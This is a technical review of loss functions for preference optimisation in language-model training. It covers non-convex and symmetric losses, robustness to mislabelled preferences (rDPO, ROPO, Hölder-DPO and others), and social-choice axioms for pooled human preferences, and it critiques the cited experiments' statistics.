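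Reid and Williamson also show that when the choice function is defined for every gap, as the sigmoid is, no convex proper loss can come arbitrarily close to a loss that only counts errors.

### The experiment with a bent exponential loss

Zhou and colleagues tested one non-convex family. They wanted to combine the strong curvature of the exponential loss, which can speed up training, with a limit on its slope, which helps a model generalise. For a number a of at least 2, their loss is

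- e^(−z) if z is at least log(2/a),
- a − (a²/4) e^z if z is smaller.

The two pieces meet with the same value and slope. The loss never exceeds a, and its gradient weight peaks at a/2 where the pieces join. As a grows, the curve approaches the exponential loss. (The main text of the paper has a going to minus infinity, which must be a slip.)

They trained Gemma 2 2B, an instruction-tuned model with two billion parameters, on UltraFeedback preferences. Each run had 200 steps of eight pairs, or 1,600 pairs. They used the AdamW optimiser with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, limited inputs to 512 tokens, and scaled down any gradient whose norm exceeded 1. They then used gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small Gemini model, to compare each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of a model trained on the exponential loss. The win rates are averages over two runs.

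| Loss | Bends below | Largest weight | Weight at z = −6 | Highest choice probability | Win rate against exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | −0.41 | 1.5 | 0.006 | 0.69 | 53.0% |
| a = 6 | −1.10 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.90 | 54.5% |
| a = 10 | −1.61 | 5 | 0.062 | 0.96 | 44.6% |
| Exponential | – | No limit | 403 | 1 | – |

The column of choice probabilities comes from the calibration test. For gaps between zero and log(a/2), the calibrated choice function is σ(2z), as for the exponential loss. Beyond that point, the weights at −z and z are (a²/4) e^(−z) and e^(−z). Their ratio stays at a²/4, so the choice probability stays at

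F(z) = a²/(a² + 4).

With a = 3, the loss pushes the gap towards infinity for every majority above 69 per cent, just as it would for a unanimous one. This resembles the lapse model, but lapses in Christiano and colleagues' model cap the probability at 0.95, and a cap of 0.69 would require people to answer at random 62 per cent of the time. At a = 2 the cap is one half and the loss is symmetric, since g(z) + g(−z) = 2. The family runs from this symmetric loss, which recovers no choice probabilities, to the exponential loss, which recovers the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

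Zhou and colleagues say that the experiment cannot support firm conclusions, though they also write that non-convexity "can bring a leverage". Two runs are too few to establish even that. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives each run's win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points. Win rates also vary between training runs, and two runs give a very imprecise estimate of that variation. A 95 per cent confidence interval based on two runs therefore extends 12.7 standard errors either side of their average. The result of 54.5 per cent would differ reliably from 50 only if the two runs were within 0.7 points of each other, and Zhou and colleagues report only the averages.

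The results also suggest noise. The curve with a = 10 is the closest of the three to the exponential loss, so its win rate should be the closest to 50 per cent, but it is the furthest away. The curves with a = 6 and a = 10 are identical for gaps above −1.10, yet their win rates differ by ten points. The description of the set-up does not give β, which affects how many pairs fall below that gap.

The exponential loss is an unusually weak baseline for testing whether non-convexity helps, so more runs against it would not settle the question. Under this loss, a pair at a gap of −6 has 403 times the weight of a pair at zero. If the other seven pairs in a batch are at zero, that pair supplies 98 per cent of the total weight. Clipping limits the size of the step but does not change that proportion. A better control would be DPO, whose logistic loss is convex and limits the slope, or an exponential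 loss that continues as a straight line below log(2/a). If the non-convex loss beat the straight-line version, that would show that reducing the weight of misranked pairs helps more than merely limiting it.

### Losses found by search

Other researchers arrived at non-convex losses without looking for them. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to write new loss functions as computer code. They used each one to train a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, scored the result on the dialogue benchmark MT-Bench, and returned the score to GPT-4 before its next proposal. After about 100 proposals, they tested the best losses on other tasks and singled out one, which they named DiscoPOP:

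g(z) = [1 − σ(z/τ)] log(1 + e^(−z)) + σ(z/τ) e^(−z), with τ = 0.05.

This loss is almost exactly the logistic loss for clearly negative gaps and the exponential loss for clearly positive ones. At a gap of zero, the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is only 0.693, so the combined loss has to rise as it changes from one to the other. It rises between gaps of about −0.12 and 0.07, where training makes the chosen answer less likely relative to the rejected one.

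Every pair starts inside this range. At a gap of zero the slope is +0.78, so the first step pushes against the recorded choice with a weight of 0.78, whereas DPO's first step pushes towards it with a weight of 0.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may help by adding randomness or by acting as a curriculum. With their β of 0.05, the range is narrow. The gradient starts to favour the recorded choice once the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has grown by a factor of 4.2, which can happen in a single update when the answer is long. They found only 1.35 per cent of training points between the local minimum and the local maximum.

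A smaller β makes the range harder to leave. At β = 0.01, the ratio must grow by a factor of about 1,340 to leave it. When Lu and colleagues used this value to train a model to write positive film reviews, the model got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspected that the local minimum was the cause. With β at 2.5 or more, the loss spiked and training collapsed.

DiscoPOP gives a pair at a gap of −6 the same weight as DPO does, so its non-convexity is unrelated to outliers. Zhou and colleagues' theorem does not apply to DiscoPOP because its curve is not monotone.

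The table compares DiscoPOP with DPO and two other losses from the search. CELL is a fixed, equal mixture of the logistic and exponential losses and is convex. PADLL is DPO's loss multiplied by 0.9 for correctly ranked pairs and by 0.45 for misranked ones. The summarisation column gives win rates against human-preferred summaries.

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4 | The same, length-corrected | Summarisation |
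|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2 ± 1.0 | 12.8 ± 0.7 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 12.0 ± 1.0 | 14.7 ± 0.7 | – |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.3 ± 0.9 | 12.3 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 1.2 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2 ± 1.0 | 14.8 ± 0.7 | 87.6 ± 1.1 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1 ± 1.0 | 14.9 ± 0.7 | 88.5 ± 1.1 |

DiscoPOP beat Lu and colleagues' own DPO run on AlpacaEval 2, but after length correction it only matched the official DPO model for the same base. On summaries, it did no better than DPO. Its lead over CELL on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than chance would easily explain, so switching between the two losses seems to work better than mixing them. That comparison doesn't show the effect of the rising segment alone, because the two curves also differ everywhere else. Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on these tasks, so its scores are probably higher than they would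 be on a fresh test.

PADLL, which is also non-convex, did at least as well as DiscoPOP in all four columns. It halves the weight of misranked pairs, so training can rank two answers wrongly when the majority is smaller than two thirds. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A. If A's gap is slightly above zero, training moves it to 1.10. If the gap is slightly below zero, the records in A's favour count half as much as those against, and training moves it to −0.29, which puts A below the other answer. The loss therefore has two minima for a single comparison. A loss calibrated to an increasing choice function cannot have two, so PADLL is not calibrated to any such function.

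*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) later searched over mirror maps, the convex functions that generate Bregman penalties, instead of loss curves. It ran the search on simulated robot tasks and then transferred the result to language models. It notes that a designer could combine such a penalty with DiscoPOP's loss curve.

The regulariser can also be non-convex. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) shows that the derivation of f-DPO can work even when the function f is not convex. The loss can still be the same convex function of the resulting reward gap as in DPO. The paper uses this freedom to counter likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. Its method, SquaredPO, reduced displacement, performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks and was more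 robust to over-optimisation.

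## Non-convex losses when some preferences are mislabelled

A bounded loss in effect discards records whose answers the policy ranks against the label by a wide margin, which helps only if those labels are wrong. Much of the argument for non-convex losses therefore depends on some labels being flipped, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. In the simplest model, every record has the same probability ε of being flipped, with ε below one half.

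### Why symmetric losses tolerate flips

Suppose the correct version of a record has reward gap z. A flip turns z into −z, so the average loss on the record is

(1 − ε) g(z) + ε g(−z).

For a symmetric loss, g(−z) = K − g(z) for some constant K, and the average becomes

(1 − 2ε) g(z) + εK.

Flips therefore shrink the expected loss by a fixed factor and add a constant. This keeps the ranking of policies the same, so the best policy on correct labels is also the best on flipped ones. The result holds for any set of policies, however restricted, and doesn't require knowing ε. But at ε = 0.4, differences in expected loss between policies shrink to a fifth, so it takes about 25 times as many records to measure them equally well.

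A symmetric loss is non-convex unless it is a straight line, such as the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z. Symmetry means that g(z) = K − g(−z) for some constant K. If g is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so g is both convex and concave and must be a straight line.

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels adds εz to DPO's loss on average, where z is the gap, because log(1 + e^z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) + z. This extra term penalises large gaps in the right direction. If 90 per cent of people prefer an answer and 20 per cent of labels are wrong, 74 per cent of the records favour that answer, and the gap that minimises DPO's loss falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

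Such flips don't change which answer wins the majority of each comparison, but DPO can still rank the answers wrongly. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 4, and people choose according to Bradley–Terry. The data contain many comparisons of A with D, B with C and C with D, but hardly any of A with B. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, DPO fits a gap of 1.32 between A and D instead of 4, and a gap of 0.95 for each of the two steps from B to D instead of 1.9. B therefore ends up 1.91 below D and 0.59 below A, although B is the better answer. This happens because flips shrink one large gap more than two smaller ones. The minimum of a symmetric loss avoids this error because it depends only on which answer wins each comparison more often.

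### Errors that favour one side

Annotators may make more mistakes in one direction, for instance by favouring the answer they read first. Nishimori and colleagues allow two flip rates, one for pairs in which the first answer is better and one for pairs in which the second is better. If the order is random, each answer comes first half the time, so the chance of a flipped label is the average of the two rates, whichever answer is better. The order in which a record lists the answers does not affect the loss, because swapping them reverses both the label and the gap. An annotator who is always right when the first answer is better, but wrong half the time when the second is better, is therefore equivalent to an even flip rate of 25 per cent.

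Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. Randomising the order of the answers does not remove this bias, because it depends on an answer's source rather than its position. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer the favoured source's answer, and the annotator flips 40 per cent of the comparisons that answer would otherwise lose. The answer then wins 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 64 per cent of the records, and a symmetric loss ranks it first.

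### SymPO

Nishimori and colleagues' method, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), replaces DPO's loss curve with one of two symmetric curves:

- the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), whose gradient weight is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.0025 at a gap of −6;
- the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat outside that range.

They argue that a reward that ranks answers correctly is enough to improve a policy. Let w be the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference policy's. The policy's gain in average true reward over the reference equals the covariance between w and the true reward, for answers drawn from the reference. This covariance is positive if w is larger for every better answer. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to three answers worth 0, 1 and 2, for an average of 1. A policy with probabilities 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 averages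 1.03, and one with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 averages 1.96. Both policies have a larger w for every better answer, so the correct order guarantees some improvement but doesn't determine how much.

The guarantee assumes that in every pair most people favour the better answer, that every pair can appear in the data, and that the reference policy gives every answer some probability. It also assumes unlimited data and a flip rate that does not depend on the content of the pair.

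Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to every loss, including DPO's, for which the best reward gap on a single pair favours the majority's choice. The example with four answers shows that this extension is too broad. Their proof needs one set of rewards that gives every pair its best gap, and after some labels are flipped, DPO may have no such set. With the sigmoid loss, widely spaced rewards in the right order bring the loss on every pair arbitrarily close to its minimum. The theoretical case for symmetric losses is therefore stronger than their theorem suggests, although training may not find the minimum of a non-convex loss.

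### Tests with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. They gave the larger digit the higher reward, drew preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and then flipped some of the labels. The table gives the percentage of new pairs in which the reward model identified the larger digit, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
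|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The unhinged loss is as symmetric as the other two but does much worse, so symmetry alone does not explain their success. The other two also flatten out on misranked pairs, which makes individual wrong labels harder to memorise. Each model went through the data 100 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. *PORT* (2026) describes the same tendency to memorise in DPO late in training. However, Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that the ordinary losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC keep the error close to zero despite flipped labels if training is short, the data are plentiful and the two kinds of example are well separated.

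For the main experiment, Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (Anthropic HH) and on 20,000 from UltraFeedback. Each run made one pass through the data with β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers against reference answers on about 1,000 test prompts, and the table gives the win rates. The experiment also tested three earlier methods for noisy labels, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO, but used only the loss function from ROPO.

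| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 5.2 points when 40 per cent of labels are flipped and by 3.0 points when no flips are added. More than half of the 5.2-point lead therefore cannot be attributed to the added flips. It could come from errors in the original labels or from a loss shape that is better suited to this learning rate. The averages are over ten sets of sampled answers, not ten training runs, so the reported significance tests do not account for variation between runs.

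### What a symmetric loss gives up

Symmetric losses recover no choice probabilities, as the calibration test showed. This also removes the effect of the reference policy on the optimum. Under DPO, the best gap for a 60 per cent majority is 0.41, and dividing it by β gives a limited change from the reference. Under the sigmoid loss, the best gap is infinite and remains so when divided by β. An unconstrained policy would always give the answer that the majority prefers, even if the majority is 51 per cent and the reference almost never gives that answer. The ramp loss has finite optima, but every gap of 1 or more is equally good, whatever the size of the majority. Fitting a separate reward model with the sigmoid loss and then running RLHF does not help, because the rewards grow without limit. In the digit experiment, Nishimori and colleagues clipped them to between −20 and 20.

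In practice, training stops long before the gaps become very large. Suppose gradient descent with small steps acts on the gap of a single pair. The sigmoid loss brings a pair with a 60 per cent majority from 0 to 0.41, DPO's optimum for that majority, in the time that DPO takes to bring a unanimous pair from 0 to 2. Bringing the same 60 per cent pair to 5 with the sigmoid loss would take 94 times as long. The learning rate and the length of training thus control how far the policy moves from the reference, as β does in DPO. A developer who extends training can no longer rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference.

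### Corrections to DPO's loss

If the flip rate is known, a convex loss can recover the true probabilities. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from any loss curve g and replace it with

[(1 − ε) g(z) − ε g(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over flips, this equals g(z), the loss on the correct label. For a symmetric loss the correction only rescales g and adds a constant, which is another way to see why such losses need none. Applied to DPO, it gives rDPO, whose loss simplifies to

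log(1 + e^(−z)) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The extra term in rDPO is linear, so it keeps the loss convex, and it cancels the εz that flipped labels add. Conservative DPO (cDPO), the upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of flipped labels, equals log(1 + e^(−z)) + εz. Its εz term penalises large gaps a second time, because flipped labels already penalise them. In the example with a 90 per cent majority and 20 per cent of labels flipped, the best gap is 2.20 for rDPO, 1.05 for DPO and 0.59 for cDPO. But cDPO limits the gap on a pair that appears only once, whereas rDPO pushes that gap towards infinity. The gradient weight in rDPO never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 2 at a flip rate of 40 per cent.

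The correction depends on a good estimate of the mislabelling rate ε. If a developer assumes 30 per cent when the true rate is 20, the best gap in the example becomes infinite. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the rate by cross-validation. They also prove that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many records as DPO needs with correct labels, which is again a factor of 25 when ε is 40 per cent. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from the normalising term.

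Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from data with 40 per cent of labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, rDPO's reviews averaged 0.99 on a sentiment classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the same as for DPO trained on correct labels. On the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88, SLiC 0.90, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Nishimori and colleagues also gave rDPO the true flip rate, but it did no better than DPO in their tests. Their appendix prints rDPO's formula with a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus sign, which would turn it into a rescaled cDPO. If their code has the same error, their comparison does not test rDPO.

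### Mixing the two losses

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds α parts of the sigmoid loss to one part of DPO's, usually with α = 14. As a pair becomes more badly misranked, its weight levels off at about a quarter of the peak. By the calibration test, this mixture still matches an increasing choice function, so its best gaps are finite, although large. For a 60 per cent majority, the best gap is 2.04, compared with 0.41 for DPO. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO part because it gives softer probabilities, which they think could help to avoid discrimination against minorities.

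ROPO also removes the 20 per cent of records with the highest losses during training and replaces some of them with new comparisons. In an experiment on summaries, 60 per cent of the records with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34 per cent of those with the highest DPO losses. The next table shows how much the loss and the filtering each contribute for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

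| Training | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new comparisons | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

In these figures, changing the loss gains 3.7 points when 40 per cent of preferences are flipped, and filtering adds only 1.7 more, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of their method. Without flips, the new loss alone scores 1.4 points below DPO.

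### Losses whose pull on outliers vanishes

Statisticians call a method "redescending" if an outlier's influence falls to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove that their loss, Hölder-DPO, is redescending. They present it as the first such method for preference optimisation, but their comparison leaves out the sigmoid loss, which is also redescending.

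Their comparison classes distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, as not redescending, but the formula they give implies that it is. Dr. DPO minimises −β′ log(average of σ(z)^(1/β′)), where β′ is an adjustable number, so each record's weight is proportional to σ(z)^(1/β′) σ(−z), which goes to zero for badly misranked pairs. At β′ = 1, minimising this loss over the whole data set maximises the average of σ(z), which is the same as minimising the sigmoid loss.

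Hölder-DPO's loss on one record is

−(1 + γ) σ(z)^γ + γ σ(z)^(1+γ),

where γ is a shape parameter and not a margin. Its calibrated choice function is σ((2 − γ)z). At γ = 1, the loss is the Savage loss minus 1, so it recovers Bradley–Terry probabilities when the labels are correct. At γ = 2, the default, the choice function is flat and the loss is symmetric: g(z) + g(−z) = −1. Above 2, a pair can run away in the wrong direction. With γ = 4 and a 90 per cent majority, training pushes any gap below −1.10 further down.

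The table compares the losses for a 90 per cent majority. Its last column gives the gradient weight at a gap of −6 divided by the weight at zero.

| Loss | Best gap, correct labels | Best gap, 20% flipped | Relative weight at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 1.05 | 2.0 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | Infinite | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| Exact likelihood of flipped labels, ε = 0.2 | Infinite | 2.20 | 0.02 |
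| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 4.79 | 3.32 | 0.26 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.0001 |
| Sigmoid | Infinite | Infinite | 0.01 |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 1 or more | 0 |

Only rDPO and the exact likelihood recover the true gap from flipped labels, and rDPO's loss is convex. A vanishing weight protects against single outliers but does not correct the probabilities. No loss can correct them without outside information, because a 74 per cent share of the records is as consistent with a 74 per cent majority and no errors as with a larger majority and some flipped labels.

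Fujisawa and colleagues trained two models on multilingual conversations with 40 per cent of labels flipped. The eight-billion-parameter model's win rates were 63.1 per cent with Hölder-DPO, 60.6 with Dr. DPO, 58.0 with DPO and 57.4 with rDPO. The order was the same for a 12-billion-parameter model. On film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO's average reward was 0.898 at γ = 1, 0.942 at γ = 2 and 0.956 at γ = 6. Only γ = 1 is calibrated to Bradley–Terry, and it did worst, which makes sense because the score measures only how positive the reviews are, not how accurate the probabilities are.

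### Errors that depend on the pair

People probably mislabel pairs more often when the answers are long or similar. If the label on pair x is flipped with probability ε_x, a symmetric loss gives that pair an average weight of 1 − 2ε_x. Training on the pair therefore still favours the better answer on average when ε_x is below one half, but the effect reverses when ε_x is above it.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a rate for each pair from features such as the lengths of the answers. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the exact likelihood

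−log[(1 − ε_x) σ(z) + ε_x σ(−z)],

which is the lapse model with a separate rate for each pair. The labels alone cannot determine both ε_x and z. If 70 per cent of records favour an answer, there may be a 70 per cent majority and no errors, or a 90 per cent majority and a flip rate of 25 per cent. Reversing every reward and replacing ε_x with 1 − ε_x also leaves the likelihood unchanged. The method therefore depends on the features and on a good start. When Xu and colleagues left out an initial stage that fits the flip rates first, accuracy on one data set fell from 97–99 per cent to 77–85.

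With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO ranked 78.8 per cent of test pairs correctly when 20 per cent of labels were wrong and 78.9 per cent when 40 per cent were wrong. Over the same increase, ROPO fell from 75.8 to 66.6 per cent and DPO from 73.9 to 65.0 per cent. However, the test favours FA-DPO, which estimates flip rates from features of each pair. Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a function of the same kind of features passed a threshold, so the features largely determined which labels were wrong. Human errors may be much less predictable from such features.

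Other recent methods reweight records instead of modelling the errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) down-weights pairs with large gaps and reports better accuracy than earlier robust methods under both random flips and flips that favour shorter answers. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who flips labels. It keeps DPO's convex loss and drops or down-weights the records with the highest scores, so robustness does not require a non-convex loss on each record.

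### Real labels

Most of these experiments deliberately flip some labels in existing data. Fujisawa and colleagues also applied Hölder-DPO to the original Anthropic HH labels and estimated that about 25 per cent were wrong. Removing the suspect records improved every method they tried, and DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. If a developer can filter the data, a robust loss may be more useful for finding doubtful records than for the final training.

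The estimate of 25 per cent is less certain. If the trained model gives every record a probability near 0 or 1, the formula returns the share near 0, which is roughly the share of labels that differ from the model's predictions. The estimate also depends on γ. In the film-review experiment, where 40 per cent of labels were wrong, it was 24 per cent at γ = 2 and 44 per cent at γ = 8.

Not every such record is a mistake. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the removed examples, they often found harmful requests to which both answers provided information, so annotators had no good option and ranked them inconsistently. Im and Li distinguish mislabelling, where a record contradicts the person's preference, from uncertainty, where the person is almost equally likely to choose either answer. If 75 per cent of people preferred one answer in every pair and everyone recorded their preference correctly,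 a quarter of the records would still go against the majority, and a symmetric loss would treat them the same way as errors.

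## What convex losses cannot guarantee when many people's choices are pooled

A preference data set usually mixes the choices of many people, who can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Training still gives each answer a single reward, so it is in effect a voting rule, and the shape of the loss curve partly determines how disagreements are resolved.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when each answer's reward can take any value, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. This happens because each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins at the minimum of the logistic loss.

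*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives red the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. The model implies that 58 per cent would choose red over blue, but only 40 per cent do.

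The outcome also depends on how often each colour appears in the data. If green makes up less than a fifth of the sampled colours, blue comes first instead.

### Two axioms

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge training losses by two conditions from the theory of voting:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone ranks answer a above answer b, the fitted reward must do so too.
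- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, then training must produce it.

The colour example violates the second condition, because the majority ranking is blue, red, green. It satisfies the first condition, as does every ranking by Borda score when all answers are compared equally often. This is because if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, A also does at least as well as B against any third answer. The second condition does not apply if the majorities form a cycle.

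Ge and colleagues then restrict the reward to a weighted sum of an answer's features, a fixed list of numbers that describes the answer. Training sets only the weights, as when a developer freezes a network and trains only its last layer. They also assume that each person ranks answers by such a weighted sum, with their own weights.

The theorem covers two kinds of loss curve: convex curves that never rise as the reward gap grows, and strictly convex curves of any shape. (The paper calls the first kind "nondecreasing" because its loss is a function of the loser's reward minus the winner's.) The only other requirement is that the curve falls below its zero-gap value somewhere. Every rule that minimises such a loss violates both axioms on some data set. The theorem applies to the logistic, exponential and hinge losses and to IPO's parabola. It does not apply to RRHF's ranking loss, which is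 already at its minimum when all rewards are equal.

### An answer that everyone prefers and training ranks lower

Ge and colleagues' construction uses three answers, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. For example, suppose the two features are detail and accuracy. Three quarters of people value accuracy three times as much as detail, and the other quarter care only about brevity. The table gives each group's scores and the rewards that Bradley–Terry training produces when everyone compares every pair.

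| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Score for the 75% | Score for the 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.51 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.80 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups prefer c′ to c, but c has the higher reward, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because the larger group's ranking is the majority ranking and the weights 1 and 3 would produce it.

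The problem is easier to see without the copies. Each of the three remaining comparisons has a 75 per cent majority, and the best Bradley–Terry fit spaces a, b and c evenly, 0.76 apart. Answers a and b differ only by one unit of detail, so detail must have a weight of 0.76 per unit. Answers b and c differ by one unit of detail and one of accuracy but are also 0.76 apart, so accuracy must have a weight of zero. Adding the copies changes the weights only slightly, to 0.71 for detail and 0.08 for accuracy, and c′ loses because it is a little less detailed than c.

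The proof uses convexity to show that the rewards of a, b and c can be equally spaced. If b's reward is not halfway between those of a and c, moving it to the midpoint replaces two unequal gaps with two gaps of the average size and leaves the gap between a and c unchanged. With a convex loss, this cannot raise the total loss. Convexity also makes the loss on badly misranked pairs grow without limit, which keeps the weights finite when people disagree.

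Because the reward is linear with only two weights, the rewards of a and b determine both weights, which determine the reward of c′. If every answer could have its own reward, training could raise the reward of c′ alone. With two weights, it can do so only by worsening the fit elsewhere. Raising it would also reduce the loss very little, because c and c′ are so similar that their rewards are nearly equal anyway. The loss from ranking them the wrong way round is only 0.03 higher than the loss from a tie.

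(Ge and colleagues' proof gives the larger group weights of 1 and 1, which would rank c above c′. Weights such as 1 and 3 correct this. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note that the proof contains a wrong value that can be corrected.)

### Whether non-convex losses escape

The theorem doesn't cover non-convex losses, which Ge and colleagues mostly set aside because convex ones are easier to optimise. But a non-convex loss can fail in the same way. The Savage loss, for example, also places a, b and c at equal steps. On the six answers, it gives weights of about 0.77 and 0.09, so c′ again loses to c.

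The symmetric sigmoid loss satisfies majority consistency for the same reason that it tolerates flipped labels. When the rewards follow the majority's order and are widely spaced, the loss on every pair is close to its minimum. If some set of weights produces that order, multiplying the weights by a large number spaces the rewards widely enough.

The sigmoid loss does not satisfy Pareto optimality in general, so the learned reward can reverse a preference that every voter shares. Ge and colleagues show this for the loss that counts disagreements between the reward and the voters, which the sigmoid loss approaches as the gaps in reward grow. Their example has six voters, 20 answers and seven features. All six voters give feature 1 more weight than feature 2. Five of the six give feature 2 more weight than feature 3, and so on round to feature 7, which five voters weight above feature 1. No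 set of weights can agree with all seven majorities, so training has to reverse at least one. Reversing the unanimous one affects a single pair of answers and adds 6 disagreements. Reversing any of the others affects three pairs and adds 12. Minimising the number of disagreements therefore reverses the unanimous preference, and so does minimising the sigmoid loss.

Ignoring the size of each majority helps with majority consistency, and a convex loss can do this too if the developer relabels each pair with only the majority's choice. Ge and colleagues prove that, with these labels, any loss curve satisfies majority consistency if it never rises as the reward gap grows and somewhere falls below its value at zero. However, they also prove that no rule for linear rewards can satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority. In their proof, one answer beats all eight others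 by majority, but no linear reward can rank it first. Whichever answer the rule places above it, some set of voters with the same majorities would unanimously prefer the majority winner to that answer.

Their alternative uses the unanimous preferences as well. It gives each answer a Copeland score, which is the number of other answers it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring answer that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms, but it searches over rankings instead of minimising a loss on reward gaps.

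### Rewards that are not linear

One objection is that a neural reward model is not a weighted sum of fixed features, since training changes the features too. The same is true of DPO's implicit reward when the policy is a language model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) tests this objection by keeping the voters' reward functions linear and making the learned reward more flexible.

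They prove that strictly convex, differentiable losses such as DPO's still violate both axioms when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Pareto optimality also fails for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers of fixed size.

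These theorems show that each such model fails on some data set, but not that failures are common. The data sets are also carefully arranged, with more answers than the model can fit independently. A network flexible enough to give every answer its own reward would satisfy Pareto optimality if all comparisons were equally frequent, but it would still violate majority consistency, as the colour example shows. This flexibility therefore helps only with Pareto optimality, and only for answers in the training data, because new answers get their rewards from whatever features the network has learned.

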